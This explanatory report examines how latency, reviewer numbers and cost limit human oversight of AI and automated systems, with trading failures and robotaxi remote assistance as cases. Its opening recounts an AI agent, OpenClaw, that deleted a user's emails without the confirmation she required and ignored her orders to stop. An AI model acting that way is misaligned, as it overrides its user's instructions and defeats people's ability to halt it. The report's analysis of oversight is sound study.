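# Human oversight of AI in production: the limits set by latency, scale and cost

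## What limits human oversight of a running AI system

Human oversight of an AI system means that at least one person monitors what the system does, evaluates its decisions and can intervene when one is wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, defines it in roughly this way in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Oversight in this sense requires a person who can keep up with the system.

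In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, saw an AI agent deleting her email in bulk but could not stop it in time. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own, using software and accounts its user gives it), and had told it to confirm before acting. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that it ignored the messages she sent from her phone ordering it to stop, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. The deletions ended only when she killed all the processes there, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The OECD's incident monitor, in its entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

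OpenClaw was running there as a production system, meaning an AI or automated system in real use whose outputs or actions have consequences. There is less research on overseeing such systems than the number of proposals suggests. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of monitoring, audit and similar controls, and finds that many describe an architecture or a prototype while fewer test one under realistic production conditions.

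A person in the loop must approve a production system's decision before it takes effect, while a person on the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), sets out four levels of oversight. A person approves every action at the first level, significant steps at the second, and only critical steps at the third. At the fourth, the person observes and may audit the actions afterwards. Yue had asked to be in the loop, but when the agent did not follow her instruction, she was only on the loop and in the wrong place to step in.

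Checking an agent's finished work often comes too late, since some of its actions are hard or impossible to undo. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they run, both for this reason and because output review misses many errors. Much of current practice does rely on people. In a survey of 86 deployed agent systems by Pan and colleagues, summarised in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before an intervention.

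Human overseers may be too slow (latency) or too few for the number of decisions (scale), or their work may cost more than the errors it prevents. These three limits interact, and simple arithmetic can explain much of how they do so.

### Latency

The time available is the time between a system's decision and the point after which nobody can prevent its effect. Latency is the delay between an event and the response to it. For a human overseer it is a sum:

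latency = signal delay + waiting + reading + deciding + acting

Oversight prevents harm only when this sum is smaller than the time available. Any one of the five terms can make the sum too large. Yue read and decided almost instantly but had to run to another machine to act.

A slow response delays a system with a human in the loop, because the system waits for the person's answer. A system with a human on the loop keeps running while the person responds, so latency determines whether they can act in time to prevent anything.

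Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for building legal duties into the software that runs an agent, works through a case of the first kind, in which an agent places purchase orders. The software holds any order of €50,000 or more for up to 600 seconds while it asks a manager, and refuses it if no manager answers. Besanson calls the time within which someone can undo an action without compounding cost its "reversibility window", and treats an escalation that takes longer than the window as no oversight. Refusing on timeout matters too, because if the software let orders through whenever managers were busy, there would be no oversight when the load was heaviest. IMDA also advises denial by default when supervisors cannot be reached. This works for purchase orders, where refusal does little more than annoy a supplier, but less well where stopping itself causes harm, as with a vehicle in traffic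 or a patient waiting for treatment.

People need a minimum amount of time to read and decide, which better alerts and faster buttons don't remove. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983, in a passage that EDPS quotes, that designers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. Since the operator cannot follow the computer's rules in real time, they can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. She concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". That seems about right for someone watching a system that makes thousands of decisions a minute, but it is too strong for a reviewer who has ten minutes to check one purchase order.

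### Scale

Even with plenty of time for each decision, there may be too many of them. The number of people an organisation needs follows from four quantities:

reviewers on duty = decisions per hour × escalation rate × handling time ÷ utilisation

The escalation rate is the share of the system's decisions that go to a person. Handling time is the time a reviewer spends on one case, measured here in hours. Utilisation is the share of reviewers' working time spent on cases.

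In an invented example, a system makes 10,000 decisions an hour and escalates 2% of them, or 200 cases. At 3 minutes per case, reviewing them takes 10 hours of work every hour. At 80% utilisation that requires 12.5 people, rounded up to 13. For round-the-clock cover, each post takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and one employee covers perhaps 34 of them after holidays, illness and training. The organisation therefore employs roughly 65 reviewers to look at 2% of decisions. The same kind of calculation determines how many driverless taxis one remote assistant can serve.

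Reviewing all 10,000 decisions would take 625 people on duty and more than 3,000 on the payroll. Operators therefore use selective review, sending people only some cases, chosen by risk or by the system's stated confidence. Regulators accept the principle of selective review. An EDPS (2026) checklist on human intervention calls for formal, fail-safe oversight where automated decisions put people's rights at high risk and allows lighter oversight elsewhere.

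Reviewing only selected cases can leave most errors unreviewed, which staffing plans tend to obscure. Suppose that 0.5% of the invented system's decisions are wrong, or 50 an hour, and that escalation works well, so that errors are ten times as common among escalated cases as overall. Then only 10 of the 50 errors reach a reviewer. Even an excellent team, with a detection rate of 80% (the share of the wrong decisions it reviews that it catches), would stop 8 of those 10, or 16% of all the system's errors.

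Escalating more cases to human reviewers makes them less attentive. Most of the cases they receive are already harmless, 190 out of 200 in the example, and escalating more raises that proportion. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that an automated monitor that wrongly flags 1% of benign actions produces 10,000 false alarms per million such actions. People who see almost nothing but false alarms stop checking carefully. This decline in attention, when a system asks a person to approve many mostly harmless actions, is called approval fatigue.

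*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on review in fields such as patents and court filings, expresses the scale limit as volume × time per item ≤ reviewer capacity. It argues that when volume exceeds this limit, reviewers skip some items or read each one less thoroughly, so the detection rate falls. Undetected errors then multiply, but the organisation sees only the errors that reviewers caught, so its records may look reassuring. Some evidence for this comes from patent offices. When examiners' promotions cut the hours allotted to each application, the examiners searched less and granted more, and the patents they granted were on average less likely to be valid.

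Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity postpones the overload by 2.6 years. The load can also jump suddenly. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting.

### Queues near full load

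An 80% utilisation looks like slack, and a manager under pressure will want to use it up. Queueing theory explains why that goes badly. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result to teams that check AI output. For a single reviewer and cases that arrive at random, it gives

mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × mean handling time

where ρ is utilisation and c² measures how much handling times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). With c² = 1, which describes many short cases and a few long ones, the middle factor drops out. At 3 minutes a case the waits are as follows.

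| Utilisation | Mean wait before review begins |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 minutes |
| 80% | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 57 minutes |
| 99% | 297 minutes |

Cases arrive in bunches, and a reviewer who is idle in the morning can't use that time to clear a bunch that arrives in the afternoon. The closer the reviewer is to full load, the longer each bunch takes to clear, and the more likely the next one is to arrive before that happens. Even at 80% load, the mean wait before review begins exceeds the 600 seconds in Besanson's purchasing example.

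Variation in handling time affects waits as much as volume does. If every case took exactly 3 minutes, the waits would halve. If the squared coefficient of variation (c²) were 4, the wait at 80% utilization would be 30 minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo expect AI assistance to increase this variation, because most AI drafts need only a quick look and a few come back later for long repairs. The queue can therefore get longer even when the average handling time falls.

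Pooling is the main defence against long waits. When several reviewers share one queue, somebody is usually free, and the formula Besanson gives for this case puts the mean wait at about 17 seconds for the 13 reviewers in the invented example. Waits still rise sharply as the team nears capacity, but pooling lets it get closer before they do. If the escalation rate rises from 2% to 2.5%, the team gets a quarter more cases and the mean wait grows about eighteenfold, to 5 minutes. At 2.6% the work equals the team's entire capacity and the queue grows without end. These figures also assume that escalations arrive at random, which is optimistic. A faulty update or an unusual day in the market makes an AI system fail in many places at once, so escalations cluster when the cases are worst.

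Reviewers will probably not let the queue grow like that, but the alternative may be more worrying. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer who wants to keep total delay down responds to congestion by checking only the riskier drafts and putting less effort into each check. This is efficient because every minute spent on one case delays all the others. Waiting times then stay acceptable, but reviewers catch fewer problems.

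### Cost

Review pays when

error probability × detection rate × loss prevented > cost of review + cost of delay

In the invented example, 13 reviewers at $40 an hour cost $520 an hour, or about $4.6 million a year. At 200 cases an hour, each review costs $2.60. Assume, as before, that 5% of the escalated decisions are wrong, and that each error costs $100 if nobody stops it. With a detection rate of 80%, a review prevents $4.00 of loss on average, more than its $2.60 cost. With a detection rate of 40%, it prevents only $2.00, so the organisation loses an average of 60 cents per review. The break-even detection rate is 52%. If delay costs another 50 cents per case, the break-even rate rises to 62%.

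A review team's wages are the same whether its members are attentive or exhausted. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on US food-benefit payments in which failed corrections still use up review time. When reviewers corrected 60% of AI-flagged errors instead of 100%, the number of jurisdictions that reached the payment-error target fell from 21 to 17 with AI-only review, and from 27 to 24 where ordinary review continued alongside.

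Reviewers also overturn correct decisions, so the share of errors they detect is not a full measure of their performance. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, accounts for this in a version of the break-even rule. Review is worthwhile only if q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the probability that the system's answer is right, r the probability that the answer is wrong after a person has reviewed it, c the cost of review and L the loss from an error. An ineffective or expensive review may fail this test for every case. Similarly, according to *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), handing a set of cases to a person raises accuracy only if the person is right more often than the model *on those cases*. The invented system is right in 95% of the cases it escalates, so a reviewer who decides them afresh and gets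 90% right makes the output less accurate, at $2.60 per review. Such a reviewer could still be worthwhile if the errors they prevent cost much more than the ones they introduce.

The share of errors that human reviewers catch depends on how much time they are paid to spend looking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this with a law from search theory, in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If reviewers catch 80% of errors in 3 minutes, they would catch 66% in 2 minutes and 42% in 1 minute. A manager who cuts reviews from 3 minutes to 1 therefore saves two thirds of the wages but loses about half of the errors that reviewers would have caught. Whether the saving is worth it depends on the stakes. The curve is an assumption, but diminishing returns of some kind seem hard to avoid.

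The same model gives an error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves. For an error that takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, but ten hours to undo if missed, the threshold is about 0.85%. Before deciding to stop, reviewers would have to check 352 outputs carefully and find no errors to establish with 95% confidence that the system is below that threshold.

Oversight also depends on how reliable reviewers believe the system is. Lijo ran a small experiment in which an AI reviewer checked AI-written briefs containing nine figures each. When told that errors were ten times rarer than the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. People may behave differently, but they have the same incentive to skip checks on a source they trust.

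The break-even formula is least reliable for rare disasters. Suppose one escalated case in 100,000 would cause a loss of $1 million. At 80% detection, review prevents $8 of expected loss per case, well above its cost of $2.60. But a reviewer in the example handles about 15 cases an hour and would see such a case only once in three or four years of work. An 80% detection rate is not a safe assumption for something the reviewer has never seen. The formula also needs a dollar value for the loss, which is hard to set when the loss is someone's health or liberty.

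### Measuring whether review is real

An organisation can satisfy every formula above on paper and still have reviewers who click "approve" without looking. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, advises setting a maximum load per reviewer and tracking a handful of quantities against it, four of which provide most of the information.

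- Queue age, the time that waiting cases have already waited. Compared with the time available, it shows whether a decision can still make a difference.
- Time per case. If the staffing plan assumed 3 minutes and the typical approval takes 15 seconds, reviewers are doing some other job than the one in the plan.
- Override rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer rejects or changes the system's decision.
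- Detection of deliberately inserted errors: known-bad cases that the organisation slips into the queue, with a safeguard that keeps them from taking effect.

The logs already contain the first three measures, but all three are ambiguous. IMDA notes that a low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping and that short response times may indicate fatigue or too much trust in the machine. But a low override rate may also mean that the system is good, and short response times may mean that the cases are easy. In the invented example, reviewers catch 80% of the 5% of cases that the system gets wrong, so the override rate should be about 4%. An observed rate of 1% could mean that the system has improved or that the reviewers have given up, and the logs alone don't show which.

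Inserted errors can show how many errors reviewers catch, because whoever inserted them knows the right answer. If 1% of the 200 hourly cases are planted, 100 of them accumulate in about two days. If reviewers catch 80 of those, the true detection rate is probably between 71% and 87%, well above the 52% at which review breaks even. With only 20 planted cases and 16 catches, the range is 58% to 92%, which is too wide to be much use once delay costs anything. The test covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Reid and colleagues suggest also using cases from the organisation's own history. People would judge these with ample time and resources, and the organisation would then see how many of the same problems reviewers catch at their normal workload. If the workload is too high, they suggest that the system slow down, pause its less important agents or wait for more reviewers.

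## Automated trading: when people react too slowly

On a modern stock exchange, software chooses the size, price and timing of most orders and sends them in milliseconds or less. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, published by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2010, cites an estimate that high-frequency trading made up more than half of US share volume, and notes that algorithms can place more than 1,000 orders a second. If a person took five seconds to approve each order, a firm trading at that rate would need 5,000 people working without a pause, and prices would have moved before they approved anything. Trading firms therefore have people supervise the software (on the loop) instead of approving each order (in the loop).

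Regulators have published detailed findings on two such failures, at Knight Capital in 2012 and at Citigroup in 2022. Neither involved a model that learns from data, but the problem of speed is the same whatever produces the orders. Knight had left old code in a conventional order-routing program, and at Citigroup a conventional program acted on a typing error.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

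Knight was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC described its failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The failure occurred in SMARS, a program that split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges.

SMARS once had a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program, which left Power Peg with no way to stop sending child orders, and did not retest it.

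In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code replaced Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes/no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed it in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody noticed, because Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check.

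At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff emails that mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Almost an hour and a half was ample time for a person to review them, but Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. SMARS sent millions of child orders from 212 parent orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 trades a second.

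Senior staff saw the problem when the market opened, as large positions built up in an account that held, among other things, trades Knight's systems could not match to an order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account but had not linked the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

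The technology team then looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold short (sold without owning them) about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost over $460 million on these positions, an average of about $10.2 million for each of the 45 minutes, or $170,000 a second. The loss depended on the prices at which Knight could close the positions, so nobody can say what the first minute alone would have cost. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, an automatic stop at the account's existing $2 million limit would have acted within about a second.

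Of the five parts of latency, reading failed before the market opened and deciding failed afterwards. Knight's staff knew early that something was badly wrong, but they did not know why, and they left the router connected while they tried to find out. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. It also thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

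### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup had a person in the loop. Two UK regulators investigated the case: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) agree on the main figures.

At 08:54 on a UK bank holiday, a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the dollar value. A unit was worth about $7,700, so the program created a basket of 349 stock orders worth $444 billion.

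The trader checked the size of the basket but looked at only one field, which relied on a data feed that was down. Without the feed, the program used −1 as the price, so the field displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were soft blocks. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click, without scrolling. A second box then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Execution began at 08:56:40, so the trader spent at most 40 seconds on the two boxes. Reading the 711 warnings at one a second would have taken about 12 minutes.

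Automatic controls stopped most of the basket, as the FCA's figures show.

| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system rejected | 7 | $7 billion |
| Further controls suspended during execution | 242 | $163 billion |
| Remained active until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
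| The market had bought by then | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Together these controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value, although the seven rejections were partly luck, since they resulted from missing data and markets closed for the holiday. The trader's choice of algorithm also helped a great deal. It spread sales over the rest of the day, so after nearly 14 minutes it had sold only $1.4 billion. If the trader had chosen immediate execution, probably no one would have had time to step in.

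Even so, $1.4 billion was 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. A European share index fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million for each minute the orders ran.

The trader took about ten minutes to notice the mistake. At 09:07, a risk screen that should have shown a long position of about $1.1 billion showed a short position of $800 million that was growing fast. After several attempts, the trader cancelled everything at 09:10:30, three and a half minutes later.

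The staff responsible for monitoring did worse. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds of the start and escalated none. Its staff were phoning other desks and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second monitoring team used a system that filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. This team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

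Citigroup already had a control that would have prevented this, but only in New York. Since 2013, the equivalent desk there had a hard block on baskets above a set total value, and in 2022 that limit was $4 billion. The London desk had only a soft warning at $100 million. Citigroup gave London the hard block eleven days after the error, and the two regulators later fined the bank a total of £61.6 million.

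### Limits in place of approval

Since nobody can approve orders one at a time, people decide in advance what the software may do, and other software enforces those limits. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the industry calls RTS 6, describes how this should work in the European Union. In the United States, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that Knight broke, for this purpose in 2010.

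Most of the protection comes from pre-trade limits, which software checks before an order leaves the firm. RTS 6 requires firms to block orders outside a set price range, orders of unusually large value or volume, and excessive numbers of messages to an exchange. Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold, that have an implausible price or size, or that look like duplicates. The broker must also control these checks itself. The SEC cites an estimate that, before the rule, 38% of US share volume went to exchanges under a broker's name without any such checks.

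A firm may want to send an order that its own limits have blocked. RTS 6 allows this only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade, after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. This puts a human back in the loop, for few enough cases that people can review each one properly. By contrast, Citigroup's soft blocks let the trader who had made the mistake override hundreds of warnings alone.

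RTS 6 also requires an execution throttle, which counts how many times a trading strategy has run and disables it after a pre-set number until a designated member of staff turns it back on. People still take time to respond, but the delay does much less damage because the strategy stays off in the meantime. Knight's router, by contrast, kept trading while people tried to work out what was wrong.

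RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk function to monitor trading in real time. Their systems must raise alerts within five seconds of an event. The people who receive the alerts must respond "in a timely manner", but RTS 6 sets no specific time limit for them, and its preamble makes allowance for the cost of a fast response.

The SEC gives the example of an algorithm that malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody detects this for two minutes, it places 120,000 orders worth $720 million. On the same assumptions, it places $30 million of orders before an alert that takes five seconds to arrive, and another $180 million if a person then needs 30 seconds to respond. So alerts can limit the damage from a fast malfunction, but they can't prevent it.

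The last resort is the kill switch, which RTS 6 calls "kill functionality". A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange where it trades. It must also know which algorithm and which trader sent each order, so it can stop one strategy without stopping the rest.

Each of these controls adds a delay. Small firms told the SEC that the checks would take away a speed advantage, and one commenter said that some firms' algorithms would stop working. The SEC accepted that this might happen but still adopted the rule for all brokers. Besides the technology, it estimated that the recurring reviews and record-keeping would take an average of 60 hours of compliance staff time per broker, which seems small compared with the work of 5,000 approvers.

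### What the limits miss

Rule 15c3-5 was already in force when Knight failed, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm satisfied it. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without asking what would happen if SMARS itself went wrong. Most of Knight's checks ran before orders reached SMARS, so they covered the 212 parent orders, which were fine, but not the millions of child orders. SMARS had a price cap, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these had. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on test data by mistake. It fixed that fault without checking whether other systems could also send bad orders.

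Limits can also go out of date. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved 5% since the order arrived. Staff raised this to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. On the day of the error it suspended only eight orders. Another control, a $100 million warning on the size of the basket, failed because missing data prevented it from calculating the size. The pop-up displayed "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found", and the trader could override that line along with all the others. It would have been better to refuse the basket by default.

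Setting limits in advance gives people time to think, but someone has to keep reviewing the limits, and that is easy to put off when nothing has gone wrong.

Even well-kept limits catch only errors that look extreme. Suppose the London trader had added one zero and tried to sell $580 million of shares. That is well below the $4 billion limit on baskets, which is 69 times the intended trade. The average across the 349 stocks would be under $2 million each, far below the $250 million limit per stock that Citigroup introduced after the error. The order would probably have passed every hard block on value that the bank now has. A tighter limit would catch it but would also stop more genuine trades, and somebody would have to examine each one. A trading strategy that loses money through orders of ordinary size at ordinary prices would not trigger any of these limits until the losses were large.

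### When stopping is costly

A kill switch cancels waiting orders, but it does not reverse trades. When Knight stopped, it held $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, long and short. RTS 6 therefore requires plans for managing open positions after a shutdown, and a way to shut down without causing market disorder. A firm that stops halfway through a hedge remains exposed to the risk it was trying to remove. If the firm normally quotes prices at which others can buy and sell, its sudden withdrawal makes trading harder for everyone else, probably at a bad moment.

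For a single firm, though, stopping early makes financial sense. If losses had built up evenly, disconnecting SMARS after one minute would have saved Knight about $450 million. If an unnecessary shutdown costs $1 million in lost business (an invented figure), Knight could have afforded 450 false alarms for each real failure of this size, and still 45 if the even-loss assumption overstates the saving tenfold. A firm in Knight's position should decide beforehand to disconnect first and look for the cause afterwards, since people in the middle of an incident tend to think they are about to find the fault.

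### AI agents as traders

Trading firms have so far given AI agents little of this work. Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that they mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Human traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents, as St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*.

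In the same speech, *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden said that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, and that relying on a human in the loop for everything an agent does is "unlikely to be realistic". Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called this a potential shift, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough. A month earlier, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026), executives at the Bank and the international Financial Stability Board had suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop.

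This is a small concession for trading, where nobody has approved individual orders for many years, but a bigger one for payments, Breeden's other example, where people have so far mostly made the final click themselves.

American regulators are at an earlier stage. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives markets, set up a task force in March 2026 whose work includes AI and autonomous systems, as Markets Media reported in *CFTC Chairman Selig Forms Innovation Task Force* (2026). The CFTC then scheduled a public forum for 28 October on whether and how its rules apply when autonomous agents trade on someone's behalf. The agenda proposed no new rule, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026).

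Pre-trade limits and kill switches should work on an AI agent much as they do on older software, because they act on the order regardless of how the agent chose it. They are weaker when agents at many firms respond to an event in the same way, because each can sell within its own limits while together they turn a fall in prices into a crash. The Bank of England is testing for this kind of herding, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, the Bank rejected the committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Breeden said the Bank is also running simulation experiments with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to find which features of an agent's design cause herding.

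One possible remedy is a kill switch for the whole market, which would limit or halt trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* describes the idea as exploratory. A false alarm would do far more damage than at a single firm, because it would also halt everyone whose systems were working properly. And if a person had to make the decision, they would have to act on a fast-moving problem before knowing its cause, as Knight's staff did in 2012.

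## Robotaxis: one remote assistant for dozens of vehicles

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software, with nobody at the wheel. When the software encounters something it can't interpret, such as an odd road closure, it can request help from a person in a distant office. That person could never answer fast enough to prevent a collision, so the software handles emergencies alone and people handle questions that can wait. Even then, a delay can create a hazard that a blocked trade doesn't, because the car may be stopped in the road.

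Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the leading American operator. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which gave more than 400,000 rides a week.

### How a car asks for help

Waymo's car starts the exchange by sending a request. The company's software passes it to an available remote assistant with the right certification, who replies with a fact or a suggested path and then returns to the pool. The car remains in control of the driving throughout. It can ignore the advice, and it should reject a path that its sensors show to be unsafe.

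Assistants do not watch particular cars, so they review only the decisions that the software escalates. This is selective review based on the software's own confidence. Its weakness is that the software sends no request when it confidently misreads a scene.

Only some requests for remote help hold up the vehicle. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says that if nobody answers, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of their questions before an assistant replies. Motional's robotaxis come to a safe stop and propose a plan, which the assistant approves or changes. The mix of requests also shifts as the software improves. Unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now.

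In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance, and so needs continuous video with little delay. Tesla allows this as a last resort, to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. The operator can take over only at 2 mph or less and can then drive at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a more limited tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. The company said in February that it had never used the tool outside training.

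### What the companies disclosed

Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026 with 14 questions about their remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), published by his office, presents their answers, including later correspondence. Its latency figures cover one-way transmission between car and assistant.

| Company | One-way latency disclosed |
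|---|---|
| Waymo | median about 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to assistant, 80 ms back |
| Zoox | worst case 333 ms |
| Aurora | none |
| Tesla | none |

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, and no other company in the group uses staff overseas. Markey's report argues that distance adds a dangerous delay, and cites research suggesting that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving unsafe. But it acknowledges that nobody has established what latency is dangerous for remote *assistance*.

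The delay caused by distance seems a minor problem for Waymo. Its average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds", which includes assigning the request, reading the scene and answering. Using a Philippine centre adds about 0.2 seconds to the round trip, or 2% of a ten-second reply. Latency matters much more when a person is driving the car remotely. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 ms, enough to hit someone who steps out in front of it. Yet Tesla, the only one of the seven that reported letting staff drive a car remotely, gave no latency figure.

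None of the seven companies would say how often people intervene. Waymo called the number a trade secret and said it reveals little about the software, since cars resolve most requests themselves. That is a reason to publish instead the share of trips on which a person's answer changed what the car did. Markey had asked for a similar figure, the proportion of sessions that altered the driving plan, and the companies didn't disclose that either.

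He also asked about crashes and near misses in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional reported none, while Waymo and May Mobility treated the answer as confidential.

### How many cars can one person serve?

Robotics researchers estimate the number of machines that one person can look after with a measure called fan-out:

fan-out = time a machine can run alone ÷ time a person spends on it + 1

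The "plus one" is the machine the person is helping while the others run alone. If each car needs ten seconds of help after every seven minutes alone, the fan-out is 420 ÷ 10 + 1 = 43. Waymo's ratio is also about 43, with 70 assistants for 3,000 vehicles.

The formula can also be used to calculate the maximum assistance time per car from the number of cars per assistant. An assistant who covers 43 cars and handles one at a time can give each car, on average, at most 1/43 of their time. So if Waymo's whole fleet is on the road, each car can receive assistance for an average of at most about 2.3% of the time, or 84 seconds per hour.

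The ceiling is higher for cars on the road, because part of the fleet is always parked or charging. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, including stops, about 1,600 are on the road at a time, or 23 per assistant. Assistants can then attend to each car for at most 4.4% of its time on the road, on average. The ceiling per ride can be calculated without assuming a speed. If 70 assistants are on duty all week, they can give 400,000 rides an average of at most 106 seconds each.

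Actual use is probably well below these ceilings. If assistants were busy all the time, requests would form a long queue and Waymo couldn't answer in seconds. The 70 also include a US team that handles collisions, talks to police and arranges towing, and not every assistant is certified for every request. The formula also leaves out waiting time, so it can make staffing look adequate while cars stand in traffic.

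Companies want each assistant to cover many vehicles because this lowers the labor cost per ride. Assuming an assistant costs $30 an hour, Waymo's remote assistance costs about 88 cents a ride. Putting a person in every car at the same wage would cost about $20 a ride, assuming a speed of 15 mph.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car stopped, as Texas law requires, and sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. These findings are preliminary and come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed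 School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Five human drivers also passed the bus, so the mistake is evidently easy to make. But the car had already stopped, and the remote check made it less safe.

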